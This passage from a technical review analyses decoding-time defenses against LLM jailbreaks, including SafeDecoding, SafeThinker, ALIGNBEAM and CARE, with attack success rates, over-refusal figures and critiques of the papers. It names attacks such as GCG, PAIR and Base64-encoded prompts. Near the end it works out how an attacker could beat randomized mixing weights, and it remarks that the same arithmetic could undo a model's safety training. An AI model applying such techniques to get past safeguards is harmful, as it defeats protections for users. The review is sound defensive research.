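Once the gate is open, the method takes the most likely tokens from either model as candidates and scores them by p_b + α(p_e − p_b). In the example, α = 0.9 gives "Sure" 0.17 and "Sorry" 0.73, while α = 0.1 gives "Sure" 0.73 and "Sorry" 0.17. At the low weight, the expert changes the choice only if its probability gap in favor of "Sorry" is more than nine times the target's gap in favor of "Sure". If self-reflection misses an attack, the expert can therefore have very little effect even when the gate opens repeatedly.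 If self-reflection raises a false alarm, the expert, which has only about 1 billion parameters, gets 90% of the weight wherever the gate opens.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without a defense and with the method, as judged by a Qwen model. In the last column, the reply already contains 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Target model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | 20 harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
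| Vicuna-7B | 96% → 4% | 86% → 2% | 76% → 6% | 67.3% → 3.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 2% → 0% | 8% → 0% | 26% → 2% | 24.8% → 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 2% | 8% → 0% | 10% → 2% | 49.4% → 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 0% | 26% → 8% | 2.7% → 1.2% |

With the same expert, SSD left Vicuna at 32.1% in the last test, so the new rules make a difference. But that test uses undisguised requests, which are easy to recognize through self-reflection.

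Even without self-reflection, the gate and the expert can stop most disguised attacks. When Shen and colleagues removed self-reflection and fixed α at 0.75, no more than 8% of GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna succeeded at any of three thresholds. Self-reflection probably matters more for limiting the damage to ordinary answers.

The case for the neuron rule itself is weaker. At a threshold of 1.0, GCG attacks succeeded 4% of the time with the neuron rule and 96% with an exponential moving average, which is also Vicuna's undefended rate. The moving average presumably never triggered the defense, because an average of signals that never exceed 1 can hardly reach 1.0. At a threshold of 0.5, the moving average stopped every GCG attack and let through 14% of PAIR attacks, compared with 2% for the neuron rule.

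| Target model | GSM8K (math) | Just-Eval (1–5) | Harmless FalseReject prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 21.5% → 17.8% | 4.29 → 4.07 | 79.2% → 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.5% → 78.8% | 4.75 → 4.47 | 22.0% → 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% → 93.3% | 4.83 → 4.73 | 60.0% → 45.1% |

FalseReject consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. With the defense, all three models answered fewer of them, a drop of 5.5 to 14.9 points. This contradicts the researchers' statement that the method does not increase false rejection.

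The expert still has to run at every token, because the gate's signal requires both models' predictions. The method generated 17.8 tokens per second, slightly more than SSD's 17.0, but the paper gives no speed for an undefended model. Self-reflection also delays the reply, since the target has to write out four scores first.

Heavy mixing also made some replies repeat their refusal endlessly, so the researchers added a limit of 128 more tokens after a refusal.

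### Sorting requests before answering them

SafeThinker, which Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, released in January, makes its main decision before the reply starts. A small classifier reads the target's internal activity on the request and gives one probability that the request is harmful and another that it is safe. If the two differ by more than 0.7, the classifier counts as confident. Each request then takes one of three routes:

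- A request that is confidently harmful gets a fixed refusal.
- A request that is confidently harmless goes to the "twin", a LoRA copy of the target with recovery training, which writes the whole answer.
- An uncertain request goes to the target and the twin together, which choose the first two tokens jointly.

For the uncertain requests, SafeThinker extends both models' lists of likely tokens until the lists have five tokens in common, as SafeDecoding does to build its candidate set. It then computes the cosine similarity between the two models' probabilities for those shared tokens. The similarity is 1 when the probabilities are in the same proportions and close to 0 when the models put most of their probability on different tokens.

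Below a threshold of 0.2, the method chooses the expert's most likely token. At or above 0.2, it uses the weighted average 0.2p + 0.8p⁺, where p is the target's probability and p⁺ is the twin's.

Two shared tokens are enough to show the difference. If the target gives "Sure" 0.80 and "I" 0.08, while the expert gives them 0.05 and 0.75, the similarity is

(0.80 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.75) / (0.804 × 0.752) ≈ 0.17

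The method therefore uses the expert's choice, "I". If the expert leans less towards refusal, giving "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "I" 0.25, the similarity is 0.96. The averaged probabilities are then 0.64 for "Sure" and 0.22 for "I", so the reply begins with "Sure". SafeDecoding, with its weight of 3, would have chosen "I". SafeThinker never shifts the probabilities further than the expert's own, so it depends more on having an expert that gives refusals a high probability.

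The takeover rule seems to add little. In the first example, the average would also have favored "I", by 0.62 to 0.20. When Fang and colleagues set the threshold to 0, which disables the rule, the ASR for replies that began with 10 harmful tokens was 3.9%, compared with 2.1% at a threshold of 0.2. For six other sets of attacks and harmful requests, the difference was at most 0.4 percentage points.

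The next table shows where the classifier for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sent each kind of prompt, and two models' ASR before and after the defense. "Jailbroken" is a set of handwritten attacks that obscure the request, for example by encoding it.

| Prompts | Judged harmless | Judged harmful | Uncertain | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | ASR, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2 | 0 | 98 | 42% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
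| AutoDAN | 0 | 7 | 93 | 28% → 0% | 17% → 0% |
| PAIR | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Jailbroken | 0 | 1 | 499 | 43.2% → 9.4% | 17.8% → 0.2% |
| DeepInception | 0 | 4 | 147 | 84.8% → 0.7% | 23.2% → 0% |
| MT-Bench | 152 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| SQL queries | 1,572 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The classifier rarely labeled a jailbreak as harmful, but it almost always flagged it as unusual. This result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.8, the classifier labeled nearly every prompt except the math problems as uncertain, while at 0.6, it passed 18 of the 100 GCG prompts as harmless. The comparison used the same prompts as the main results, so the 0.7 threshold may work less well on other prompts.

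The 9.4% figure for Jailbroken may overstate the danger. In the failure that Fang and colleagues print, a Base64-encoded prompt asks for a program to hack a government database, and Qwen instead replies with a passage about painting a nude portrait.

To see what each part contributes, they removed parts of the system on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Setup | 20 harmful tokens | AutoDAN | Jailbroken | DeepInception |
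|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 78.8% | 17% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Full SafeThinker | 5.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Target answers requests judged harmless | 43.3% | 1% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Target answers uncertain requests | 43.6% | 3% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| Twin answers everything | 0.6% | 3% | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| Joint decoding for everything | 7.9% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The third row shows what happens without the twin when the classifier misses an attack. The classifier lets through many replies that already have a harmful opening, and the target continues them. In the full system, the twin can break off a harmful answer, so a classifier error is much less serious.

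The last row helps explain SafeDecoding's failure on this kind of attack. Joint decoding changes only two tokens, but it reduced the attack success rate from 78.8% to 7.9%. Two tokens can apparently make a reply safe if they come right after the harmful opening and the expert has learned to refuse at that point.

However, the twin alone did best against harmful openings and nearly as well as the full system against most other attacks. Unlike SafeDecoding's expert, which was a poor assistant by itself, the twin was also trained on harmless examples, and it already writes nearly all of the full system's answers to ordinary requests. Using only the twin would therefore give an operator about the same quality with a simpler system.

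That quality was close to the original. Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 6.56 to 6.39 and its SQL accuracy from 97.0% to 92.9%, while its math score barely changed. Qwen's MT-Bench score fell from 7.01 to 6.92. None of these tests contains many harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the ones most likely to get the fixed refusal by mistake.

Fang and colleagues describe the added time per token as negligible. They measured it on math and SQL prompts, which Qwen's classifier always sent straight to the twin, so at least for Qwen the figures exclude the time that joint decoding adds.

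### Writing the refusal without mixing anything

After a detector fires, a defense can also begin the refusal for the target model. In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi preset the first one or two tokens of the reply, as in "Sorry, I can't", and let the target continue from there. This is the limiting case of mixing, p + α(p⁺ − p), in which α = 1 and the expert gives each preset token a probability of 1. It requires no second model.

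The detector uses gradients, which describe how a small change to each model weight would change the probability of a reply. For every request, it computes one gradient for the reply "Sure" and one for "Sorry". It compares both with the gradients of 10 unsafe sample prompts, using only the parts of the model where unsafe and safe samples differed most. It flags the request if both similarities exceed their thresholds. An earlier detector, GradSafe, used only "Sure".

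The results are averages over Llama-2-7B, Mixtral-8×7B and Qwen-2-7B. False alarms are harmless requests that a system refuses or flags.

| Test | False alarms: undefended | False alarms: GradSafe | False alarms: Gradient-Controlled | ASR: undefended | ASR: GradSafe | ASR: Gradient-Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 15.5% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 32.3% | 33.6% | 27.3% |
| XSTest | 57.6% | 7.1% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
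| AdvBench | – | – | – | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The XSTest figures for Gradient-Controlled Decoding cannot be based on complete replies, because a defense that only adds refusals cannot reduce refusals of harmless requests from 57.6% to 3.3%. The paper's numbers probably count what the detector flags and ignore refusals by the model itself. "ASR" would then mean the share of attacks that the detector misses. The paper's claim of 52% fewer false alarms than GradSafe roughly fits the XSTest results, but false alarms increased on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages.

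The researchers' guarantee of a safe first token applies only to requests that the detector flags. On ToxicChat, the detector missed more than a quarter of the attacks, and the target answered those without protection. Even when the detector correctly flags an attack, the target can follow "Sorry, I can't" with a sentence that starts with "However". A false alarm nearly always produces a refusal, because the target's predictions don't affect the first words. In SafeDecoding, by contrast, a target that strongly favors a normal answer can outweigh an uncertain expert.

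The detector added 13 to 18 milliseconds to the wait for the first token, which was 80 to 101 milliseconds without it. It also needs memory for the gradients. Chiniya and colleagues did not report results for automated jailbreaks such as GCG or measure the quality of ordinary answers.

### When the danger is in the picture

"How do I run faster?" is a harmless question from someone in a park, but not from someone at the edge of a cliff. A model that reads images therefore has to consider the picture as well as the words. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly considered the picture. In ordinary conversations, it recognized 7.3% of the situations that a picture made unsafe, and the same percentage when they replaced every picture with a blank one.

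Their method, SafeCoDe, runs the model on the real picture and again on a copy blurred by random noise, and computes

z_real − α·z_noisy

Predictions based on the words alone are similar in both runs, so the subtraction weakens them and strengthens predictions that depend on the picture. Neither set of predictions is safe or harmful in itself. Instructive Decoding works similarly, subtracting predictions made without the real instruction.

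In a second step, a stronger model describes the picture, and a judge model uses the description, the picture and the question to decide whether the situation is safe. For about the first five tokens, SafeCoDe raises the logits of refusal tokens if the verdict is "unsafe" and lowers them if it is "safe".

The contrast alone raised recognition of unsafe situations only from 7.3% to 9.5% in conversation, and from 14.5% to 29.1% when the model acted as a robot's assistant. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 5.0% to 3.8%. These rates measure judgment about situations, not resistance to jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues report that the full method balanced the two kinds of error best on four models and preserved ordinary abilities.

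SafeCoDe's judge can make worse mistakes than an ordinary gate. A gate that misses an attack usually leaves the target as likely to refuse as it was without the defense, but if the judge wrongly classifies a situation as safe, the method makes a refusal less likely.

### Translating an expert's predictions

Fine-tuning a model for a specialty such as medicine or finance often removes part of its safety training. The best available safety expert for that model may come from a family with a different vocabulary. ALIGNBEAM, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general chat model, as the expert for models based on Llama and DeepSeek. ALIGNBEAM calls the target the "draft" model and the expert the "anchor".

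At each step, both models predict the next token, and ALIGNBEAM then goes through the anchor's 50 most likely tokens as follows:

1. It turns the anchor's token into text.
2. It divides that text into tokens of the target's vocabulary.
3. If the result is a single token d, it adds α·p_s + (1 − α)·p_d to the score of d, where p_s is the anchor's probability for its token and p_d is the target's probability for d.
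4. After the last token, it rescales all the scores to add up to 1.

With the default α of 0.5, this is the average of the two probabilities. In an invented example, "Unfortunately" is one token for the anchor but two for the target, "Un" and "fortunately".

| Anchor's token | Anchor | Target | Average | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.44 |
| Sorry | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.18 |
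| Unfortunately | 0.10 | – | Skipped | – |
| Sure | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.38 |

The reply would start with "I". The formula excludes any token outside the anchor's top 50, even if the target gives it the highest probability. If two of the anchor's tokens map to the same target token, the formula as written adds their scores and so counts the target's probability twice.

When the two models come from different families, about 12% of the anchor's tokens split into several pieces. ALIGNBEAM has three variants for handling these tokens. Drop, the default, skips them, as in the table. First gives the average to the first piece, so if the target gave "Un" a probability of 0.02, "Un" would score 0.06 before rescaling. Exact keeps only one-to-one matches, which, as described, is the same as Drop, and the two gave almost identical results. With either one, the math model DeepSeek-Math refused 80.6%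 of AdvBench requests, compared with 93.8% with First.

### Six mixed tokens and three possible replies

ALIGNBEAM mixes predictions only at the start of the reply, for six tokens by default. The three highest-scoring first tokens each begin a separate reply, called a beam. The method extends each beam by five more mixed tokens, choosing the highest-scoring token each time. The target then finishes all three replies alone, and a judge model rates their harmfulness from 1 to 5. The user receives the reply rated least harmful.

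The first few mixed tokens matter most. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with a higher α of 0.85, mixing the first three tokens raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 30.4% to 92.7%, and mixing the first 20 raised it to 97.3%. DeepSeek-Math needed 20 mixed tokens because it often followed its refusal with a harmful answer when only six were mixed. Even 20 did not eliminate the problem.

The table compares the five targets with and without ALIGNBEAM. The first column of results counts refusal phrases. The other columns give the share of replies that each benchmark's judge did not accept as safe, calculated from the published accuracy.

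| Target model | AdvBench: refusals | AdvBench: unsafe | HarmBench: unsafe | WildJailbreak: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 17.5% → 94.4% | 47.5% → 1.7% | 50.9% → 8.4% | 78.5% → 69.9% |
| MedLlama-3-8B (medical) | 40.2% → 91.7% | 40.8% → 1.0% | 64.7% → 11.4% | 77.5% → 72.9% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 21.5% → 1.9% | 35.9% → 9.0% | 56.8% → 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2% → 80.6% | 53.1% → 8.7% | 58.1% → 15.0% | 80.8% → 74.4% |
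| Qwen3-8B, base (same vocabulary) | 91.9% → 95.8% | 4.4% → 0.6% | 19.2% → 10.2% | 72.4% → 67.4% |

The translation clearly works, since a Qwen model made Llama-based specialists refuse most harmful requests. The same 3-billion-parameter anchor also steered a base Llama model with 70 billion parameters, cutting unsafe replies on AdvBench from 43.5% to 0.6%. But the AdvBench and HarmBench requests are undisguised. On WildJailbreak, which contains disguised ones, at least two-thirds of the replies from four of the five models remained unsafe, and the financial model became slightly worse. (The paper describes that model's accuracy as rising to 41.4%, but its own table gives 43.2% without the defense.)

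Chawla and colleagues attribute the weak results on WildJailbreak to the short window, since long prompts can lead to harm after the sixth token. Another possible cause is that the anchor, like the target, fails to recognize the disguised attacks. This second explanation is more likely because DeepSeek-Math improved by only 6.4 points despite its window of 20 tokens. An anchor that recognizes fewer attacks than the target can evidently make the target less safe. Applying ALIGNBEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has safety training, raised unsafe replies on WildJailbreak from 37.8% to 48.0%.

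They also tried an anchor without safety training, the base version of the same Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B still refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests, and the researchers credit the beams with this part of the effect. Their other results suggest that the supposedly unaligned anchor may already have tended to refuse such requests. Using the beams and judge with no further mixed steps produced only 30.4% refusals, and the base version of Qwen3-8B refused 91.9% of the requests with no defense.

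### What ALIGNBEAM costs

Because ALIGNBEAM mixes predictions for every request, the anchor's tendency to refuse also affects harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3%. On the harmless half of JailbreakBench, it rose from 10% to 26%. The paper also reports a rise from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest as over-refusal, but those rates cover all 450 prompts, including 200 that a model should refuse.

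With a smaller anchor, the target model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 70.7% of harmful HarmBench requests and 62.8% of harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts when the anchor had 0.5 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter anchor, the rates were 94.6% and 41.1%.

The judge is the closest thing ALIGNBEAM has to a gate, but it can only choose among three finished replies. The user therefore still receives a harmful reply if all three are harmful, and a refusal if all three refuse a harmless request. Removing the judge did not make the system less safe on most tests, and AdvBench refusals rose from 94.4% to 97.9%.

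Accuracy on specialist tasks barely changed, falling from 77.0% to 76.6% for DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K and from 13.1% to 12.7% for MedLlama on medical questions. Both tests used a single beam and a more permissive prompt for the anchor, so they do not measure the setup that produced the safety results. The medical scores are also too low to be informative, since random guessing would score higher on a multiple-choice test with four or five options.

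Because the defense writes three replies, responding took 4.9 to 6.6 times as long with the default settings as without the defense. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. A version with one beam and three mixed tokens took about twice as long as using no defense and kept roughly 80% of the safety gain.

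## What later studies found when they retested the 2024 methods

Several researchers who proposed new defenses retested SafeDecoding for comparison, using newer models and other judges. It still stopped most disguised prompts, but estimates of how much it damaged ordinary answers varied, and it made one recent model easier to attack in some tests.

These researchers want their own methods to look better and may not have tuned SafeDecoding as carefully, so a good result for SafeDecoding in such a comparison is more convincing than a bad one.

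### SafeDecoding on newer models

Shen and colleagues compared their gated method with SafeDecoding on five models, using Qwen-max as the judge. Fang and colleagues compared SafeThinker with SafeDecoding on three models, using DeepSeek as the judge. The table gives attack success rates without and with SafeDecoding. In the "20 tokens" column, the reply already contains 20 tokens of a harmful answer. The last column gives the share of harmless FalseReject prompts that the model answered.

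| Judge | Target model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | 20 tokens | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | Vicuna-7B | 96% → 0% | 86% → 0% | 76% → 4% | – | 67.3% → 67.3% | 79.2% → 49.9% |
| Qwen-max | Llama 2 chat, 7B | 2% → 0% | 8% → 2% | 26% → 6% | – | 24.8% → 27.9% | – |
| Qwen-max | Llama 2 chat, 13B | 10% → 0% | 0% → 2% | 18% → 6% | – | 23.9% → 23.6% | – |
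| Qwen-max | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 8% → 2% | 10% → 8% | – | 49.4% → 46.1% | 22.0% → 29.7% |
| Qwen-max | Qwen3-8B | 0% → 2% | 6% → 14% | 26% → 16% | – | 2.7% → 13.3% | 60.0% → 49.9% |
| DeepSeek | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7% → 0% | 17% → 0% | 9% → 0% | 23.2% → 0.7% | 78.8% → over 80% | – |
| DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42% → 1% | 28% → 2% | 70% → 14% | 84.8% → 1.3% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | – | – | – | 78.5% → 0.8% | 32.1% → 32.1% | – |

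The Vicuna results closely match those of Xu and colleagues, who measured 4%, 0% and 4% for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR by phrase matching. Phrase matching therefore does not seem to have made SafeDecoding look much better than it was on that model.

The results from Fang and colleagues are also good evidence for SafeDecoding because they sampled the replies, a harder condition that had slightly weakened the method in Xu and colleagues' own tests. In Fang and colleagues' test, it was least effective on Qwen2.5-7B, where 14% of PAIR attacks and 13.8% of "Jailbroken" prompts got through. Without a defense, 43.2% of the "Jailbroken" prompts got through.

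SafeDecoding did little against attacks in which the reply already contained part of a harmful answer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng had found the same on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The largest improvement was on Llama-3.1-8B with 40 harmful tokens already in the reply, where the attack success rate fell from 46.4% to 34.8%.

### Why Qwen3-8B became less safe

Without a defense, Qwen3-8B almost always broke off a harmful answer. Only 9 of 330 attacks succeeded when the answer already contained 20 harmful tokens. With SafeDecoding, 44 succeeded, and the results with 10 and 40 tokens were similar. This increase is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the rise in successful AutoDAN prompts from three to seven out of 50.

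Fang and colleagues saw large improvements on Qwen2.5-7B, but that model was much easier to attack than Qwen3. That difference explains why SafeDecoding did not help Qwen3 much, but not why it did harm.

In a further experiment, Shen and colleagues kept SafeDecoding's mixing procedure but replaced its expert, first with a LoRA copy of the target model given recovery training, and then with a small model given the same kind of training. The table gives the attack success rates.

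| Target model and attack | No defense | Original expert | Copy with recovery training | Small model with recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 96% | 0% | 46% | 92% |
| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 76% | 4% | 62% | 16% |
| Vicuna-7B, 20 tokens | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B, 20 tokens | 24.8% | 27.9% | 7.3% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20 tokens | 49.4% | 46.1% | 44.5% | 7.3% |
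| Qwen3-8B, 20 tokens | 2.7% | 13.3% | 7.9% | 2.7% |

On Qwen3, mixing in either fine-tuned copy of the target raised the attack's success rate, while mixing in the small model left it unchanged. Brief fine-tuning may therefore have weakened Qwen3's ability to stop partway through an answer. With a mixing weight above 1, SafeDecoding would amplify that loss, just as it amplifies a shift toward refusal. Testing the fine-tuned copies on their own would show whether this is right.

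The table also shows how much SafeDecoding depends on its expert. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding stopped every GCG attack with its original expert, but 92% succeeded with the small one. Shen and colleagues conclude that their own method's advantage comes from its algorithm, not from its expert or training data. The Vicuna results support this, but the Llama 3.1 results do not. On Llama 3.1, the small expert cut the success rate to 7.3% even with SafeDecoding's simpler procedure, compared with 3.6% for their full method.

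One result conflicts with SafeThinker's. In SafeThinker, mixing two tokens with a recovery-trained copy of Llama-3-8B cut the success rate of attacks with 20 harmful tokens to 7.9%. In the similar test on Llama 3.1 above, the rate fell only from 49.4% to 44.5%. Some of the guided tokens in the Llama 3.1 test must have come after the harmful opening, since otherwise the small expert would have had no effect either. A more likely explanation is that one copy learned to recover better than the other. Fang and colleagues' copy had stopped nearly all of these attacks when it wrote the replies alone.

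### Did the defense damage ordinary answers?

The two studies' results differ most on mathematics. The next table shows scores on GSM8K and on a test of general answers, with and without SafeDecoding.

| Study | Target model | GSM8K | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated method | Vicuna-7B | 21.5% → 10.5% | Just-Eval: 4.29 → 4.01 |
| Gated method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.5% → 68.7% | Just-Eval: 4.75 → 4.45 |
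| Gated method | Qwen3-8B | 93.2% → 82.3% | Just-Eval: 4.83 → 4.31 |
| SafeThinker | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 72.3% → 72.2% | MT-Bench: 6.56 → 5.80 |
| SafeThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.7% → 89.1% | MT-Bench: 7.01 → 7.01 |

The choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related. The scoring also differed. GPT-3.5 judged the answers in one study, and a program checked the final number in the other, but each study scored its defended and undefended answers the same way.

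The number of guided tokens is a better candidate explanation for the difference. Shen and colleagues attribute SafeDecoding's losses partly to a "uniform probability correction applied to all tokens", although the published method corrects only two. If they ran it on the whole answer, an expert trained only to refuse could have disrupted every step of a calculation. Guiding two tokens should do much less damage, which would fit the unchanged math scores in the SafeThinker study. But neither paper reports the α or m used for its SafeDecoding baseline, so this explanation is uncertain.

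The quality of general answers also fell more than Xu and colleagues had reported. Vicuna's Just-Eval score fell by 0.28 in the retest, compared with 0.04 in their paper. The MT-Bench score fell by 12% on Llama-3-8B but barely changed on Qwen2.5-7B. Fang and colleagues attribute "severe performance degradation" to SafeDecoding in general, even though Qwen scored slightly higher on MT-Bench with SafeDecoding than with SafeThinker.

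The ALIGNBEAM paper exaggerates the method's lead over older methods in a similar way. Chawla and colleagues compared ALIGNBEAM with proxy-tuning and a form of contrastive decoding on the base version of Qwen3-8B. On HarmBench requests that come with extra context, ALIGNBEAM gained 25.8 points over having no defense and the next-best method gained 11.3, so ALIGNBEAM led by 14.5 points. A table caption wrongly gives the lead as 25.8 points.

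### Refusing harmless questions

Xu and colleagues had not tested SafeDecoding on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Shen and colleagues did so with the FalseReject prompts, and Vicuna answered 79.2% of them without a defense and 49.9% with SafeDecoding. This was the largest drop among the five defenses they tried on Vicuna. With a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly, Vicuna answered 63.9%, about the same as with Shen and colleagues' own method.

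Results on the other two models were more mixed. On Qwen3-8B, all five defenses reduced the share of answered prompts to between 45% and 51%, so SafeDecoding was no worse than the rest. On Llama 3.1, the share rose from 22.0% to 29.7%, but that figure warrants caution because the paper marks it with an asterisk that the main text does not explain.

They also used XSTest, but their error rate combines refusals of safe prompts with harmful answers to unsafe ones. With SafeDecoding, the error rate rose from 14.0% to 25.0% for Vicuna and from 13.6% to 22.0% for Qwen3, and fell from 15.6% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1. If the defense did not make Vicuna answer more unsafe prompts, it must have made it refuse about 50 more safe ones, which is a fifth of the safe prompts in the test. Part of this increase could again come from guiding more than two tokens.

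Other kinds of defense also make models refuse more harmless prompts. Chawla and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a separate model that filters requests, in front of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The filter raised refusals on AdvBench to 99.4%, but it also increased refusals of harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts from 11.0% to 34.5%, a larger increase than ALIGNBEAM caused.

### The same replies, scored in two ways

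An experiment with ALIGNBEAM shows how much the results depend on the scoring method. Chawla and colleagues replaced its usual Qwen expert with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to guide the base version of the same model. They scored the replies to 520 AdvBench requests both by phrase matching and with a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers.

| How an attack counts as successful | No defense | With the Llama expert |
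|---|---|---|
| The reply contains no listed refusal phrase | 82.5% | 92.9% |
| The classifier judges the reply harmful | 47.5% | 0.4% |

The defense made the model less safe as measured by phrase matching, but it stopped nearly every attack according to the classifier. Chawla and colleagues explain that the Llama expert declines politely in words that are not on their list of refusal phrases. The list includes "I cannot" but not "I can't", so phrase matching would count a reply such as "I can't help with that" as a successful attack.

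The classifier has a weakness too, because it can rate nonsense as harmless. It rated 52.5% of the undefended replies as harmless, although only 17.5% contained a refusal phrase. Many of the others were incoherent or repetitive. A defense that turned every answer into nonsense would therefore score very well, so a safety score means little without a measure of quality.

### CARE: deleting harmful text and trying again

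In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a close variant of ROSE for both safety and quality. They took the main predictions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under a safe system prompt and subtracted predictions from an uncensored version of the model under ROSE's handwritten reverse prompt. ROSE itself uses the same model for both sets of predictions, so this was not an exact retest.

The tests used BeaverTails, a dataset for evaluating safety and answer quality. HarmBench's classifier labeled each reply as harmful or harmless. For quality, GPT-4o compared each reply with a reply GPT-4o had written, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model won.

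As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful replies fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. But among replies that had been safe without the contrast, the quality score fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

This collapse follows from the formula, because subtraction narrows the gaps between the scores of tokens on which the two sets of predictions agree. At the sampling temperature of 0.7 that Hu and colleagues used, an α of 0.5 has the same effect on these tokens as raising the temperature to 1.4, and an α of 0.75 has the same effect as raising it to 2.8. At α = 1, the choice between them is random. ROSE avoids most of this damage by using greedy decoding and a moderate α. The result shows that the contrast is unsafe to use with sampling at high weights, not that ROSE's own settings ruin ordinary answers.

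CARE tries to limit the damage by intervening only after a warning. It works as follows:

1. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens of the reply, so the user sees the text with a delay.
2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model checks the request and everything written so far.
3. If the guard finds the text unsafe, the system deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the model to its earlier state.
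4. The model writes 40 new tokens with some form of intervention, and the guard checks again, for up to five attempts.

Hu and colleagues propose self-critique as the intervention, although contrastive decoding is also possible. They show the model the request and its partial answer and ask for a brief self-criticism that begins with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism replaces the deleted text in the reply, and the model continues from there. Like a preset refusal, the criticism changes the text the model continues without adjusting the probabilities, but unlike one, it can come in the middle of an answer.

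The table compares the results. The last column gives the average number of tokens the user has to wait for, including the initial delay.

| Intervention | Harmful replies | Quality | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast on every token, α = 1 | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| Rollback and a new sample | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66 |
| Rollback and contrast, α = 0.5 | 9.17% | 57.70 | 65 |
| Rollback and contrast, α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 | 58 |
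| One rollback, then contrast to the end, α = 1 | 3.54% | 45.41 | 40 |
| Rollback and the opening phrase alone | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54 |
| Rollback and self-critique | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57 |

Restricting the contrast to flagged passages restored most of the quality. At α = 0.5, this was only slightly safer than deleting the passage and sampling again. At α = 1, it was about as safe as self-critique, but quality was six points lower. Much of self-critique's safety benefit came from its apologetic phrase, since inserting the phrase without asking for criticism reduced harmful replies from 10.06% to 6.09%.

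With a longer buffer of about 120 tokens, harmful replies fell further, to roughly 1%, but quality also declined. With a short buffer, allowing more attempts stopped helping once the rate of harmful replies reached about 4.5%.

The comparison favors CARE because the same guard classifier triggers its rollbacks and scores the finished replies. CARE therefore deletes the passages that would count against it, and harmful text that the guard misses counts as safe. Comparisons between the rollback variants are fairer because they all have this advantage.

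The guard also has 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model it protects. Hu and colleagues suggest using smaller guards. They acknowledge that the system doesn't intervene if an attack fools the guard, and that it continues with the reply if all five attempts fail.

### Attackers who know about the defense

Xu and colleagues suggested choosing α and the number of guided tokens at random, but neither Shen and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues report testing this. Chawla and colleagues did not test ALIGNBEAM against attacks tailored to the defense.

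Random settings could even help a persistent attacker. In the earlier example with a hesitant expert, SafeDecoding chose the refusal token whenever α was above about 1.95, so it would always choose that token at the usual setting of 3. If the operator instead drew α evenly from the range between 1 and 5, it would be too low in about 24% of attempts. An attacker who sent the same prompt ten times would have a 93% chance of getting at least one value that low. Restricting α to values above 2 would prevent this, but only for this prompt. If a prompt makes the expert at least as likely to comply as the target model, no positive α changes the outcome.

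The same arithmetic can also be turned against a model's safety training, by anyone who can change its predictions as it writes.

### Larger models and real services

The largest target model in these retests of SafeDecoding was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the newest was Qwen3-8B, from 2025. Both are small compared with leading commercial models. SecDecoding and ALIGNBEAM steered models with 70 billion parameters or more, but those results come from the methods' own developers.

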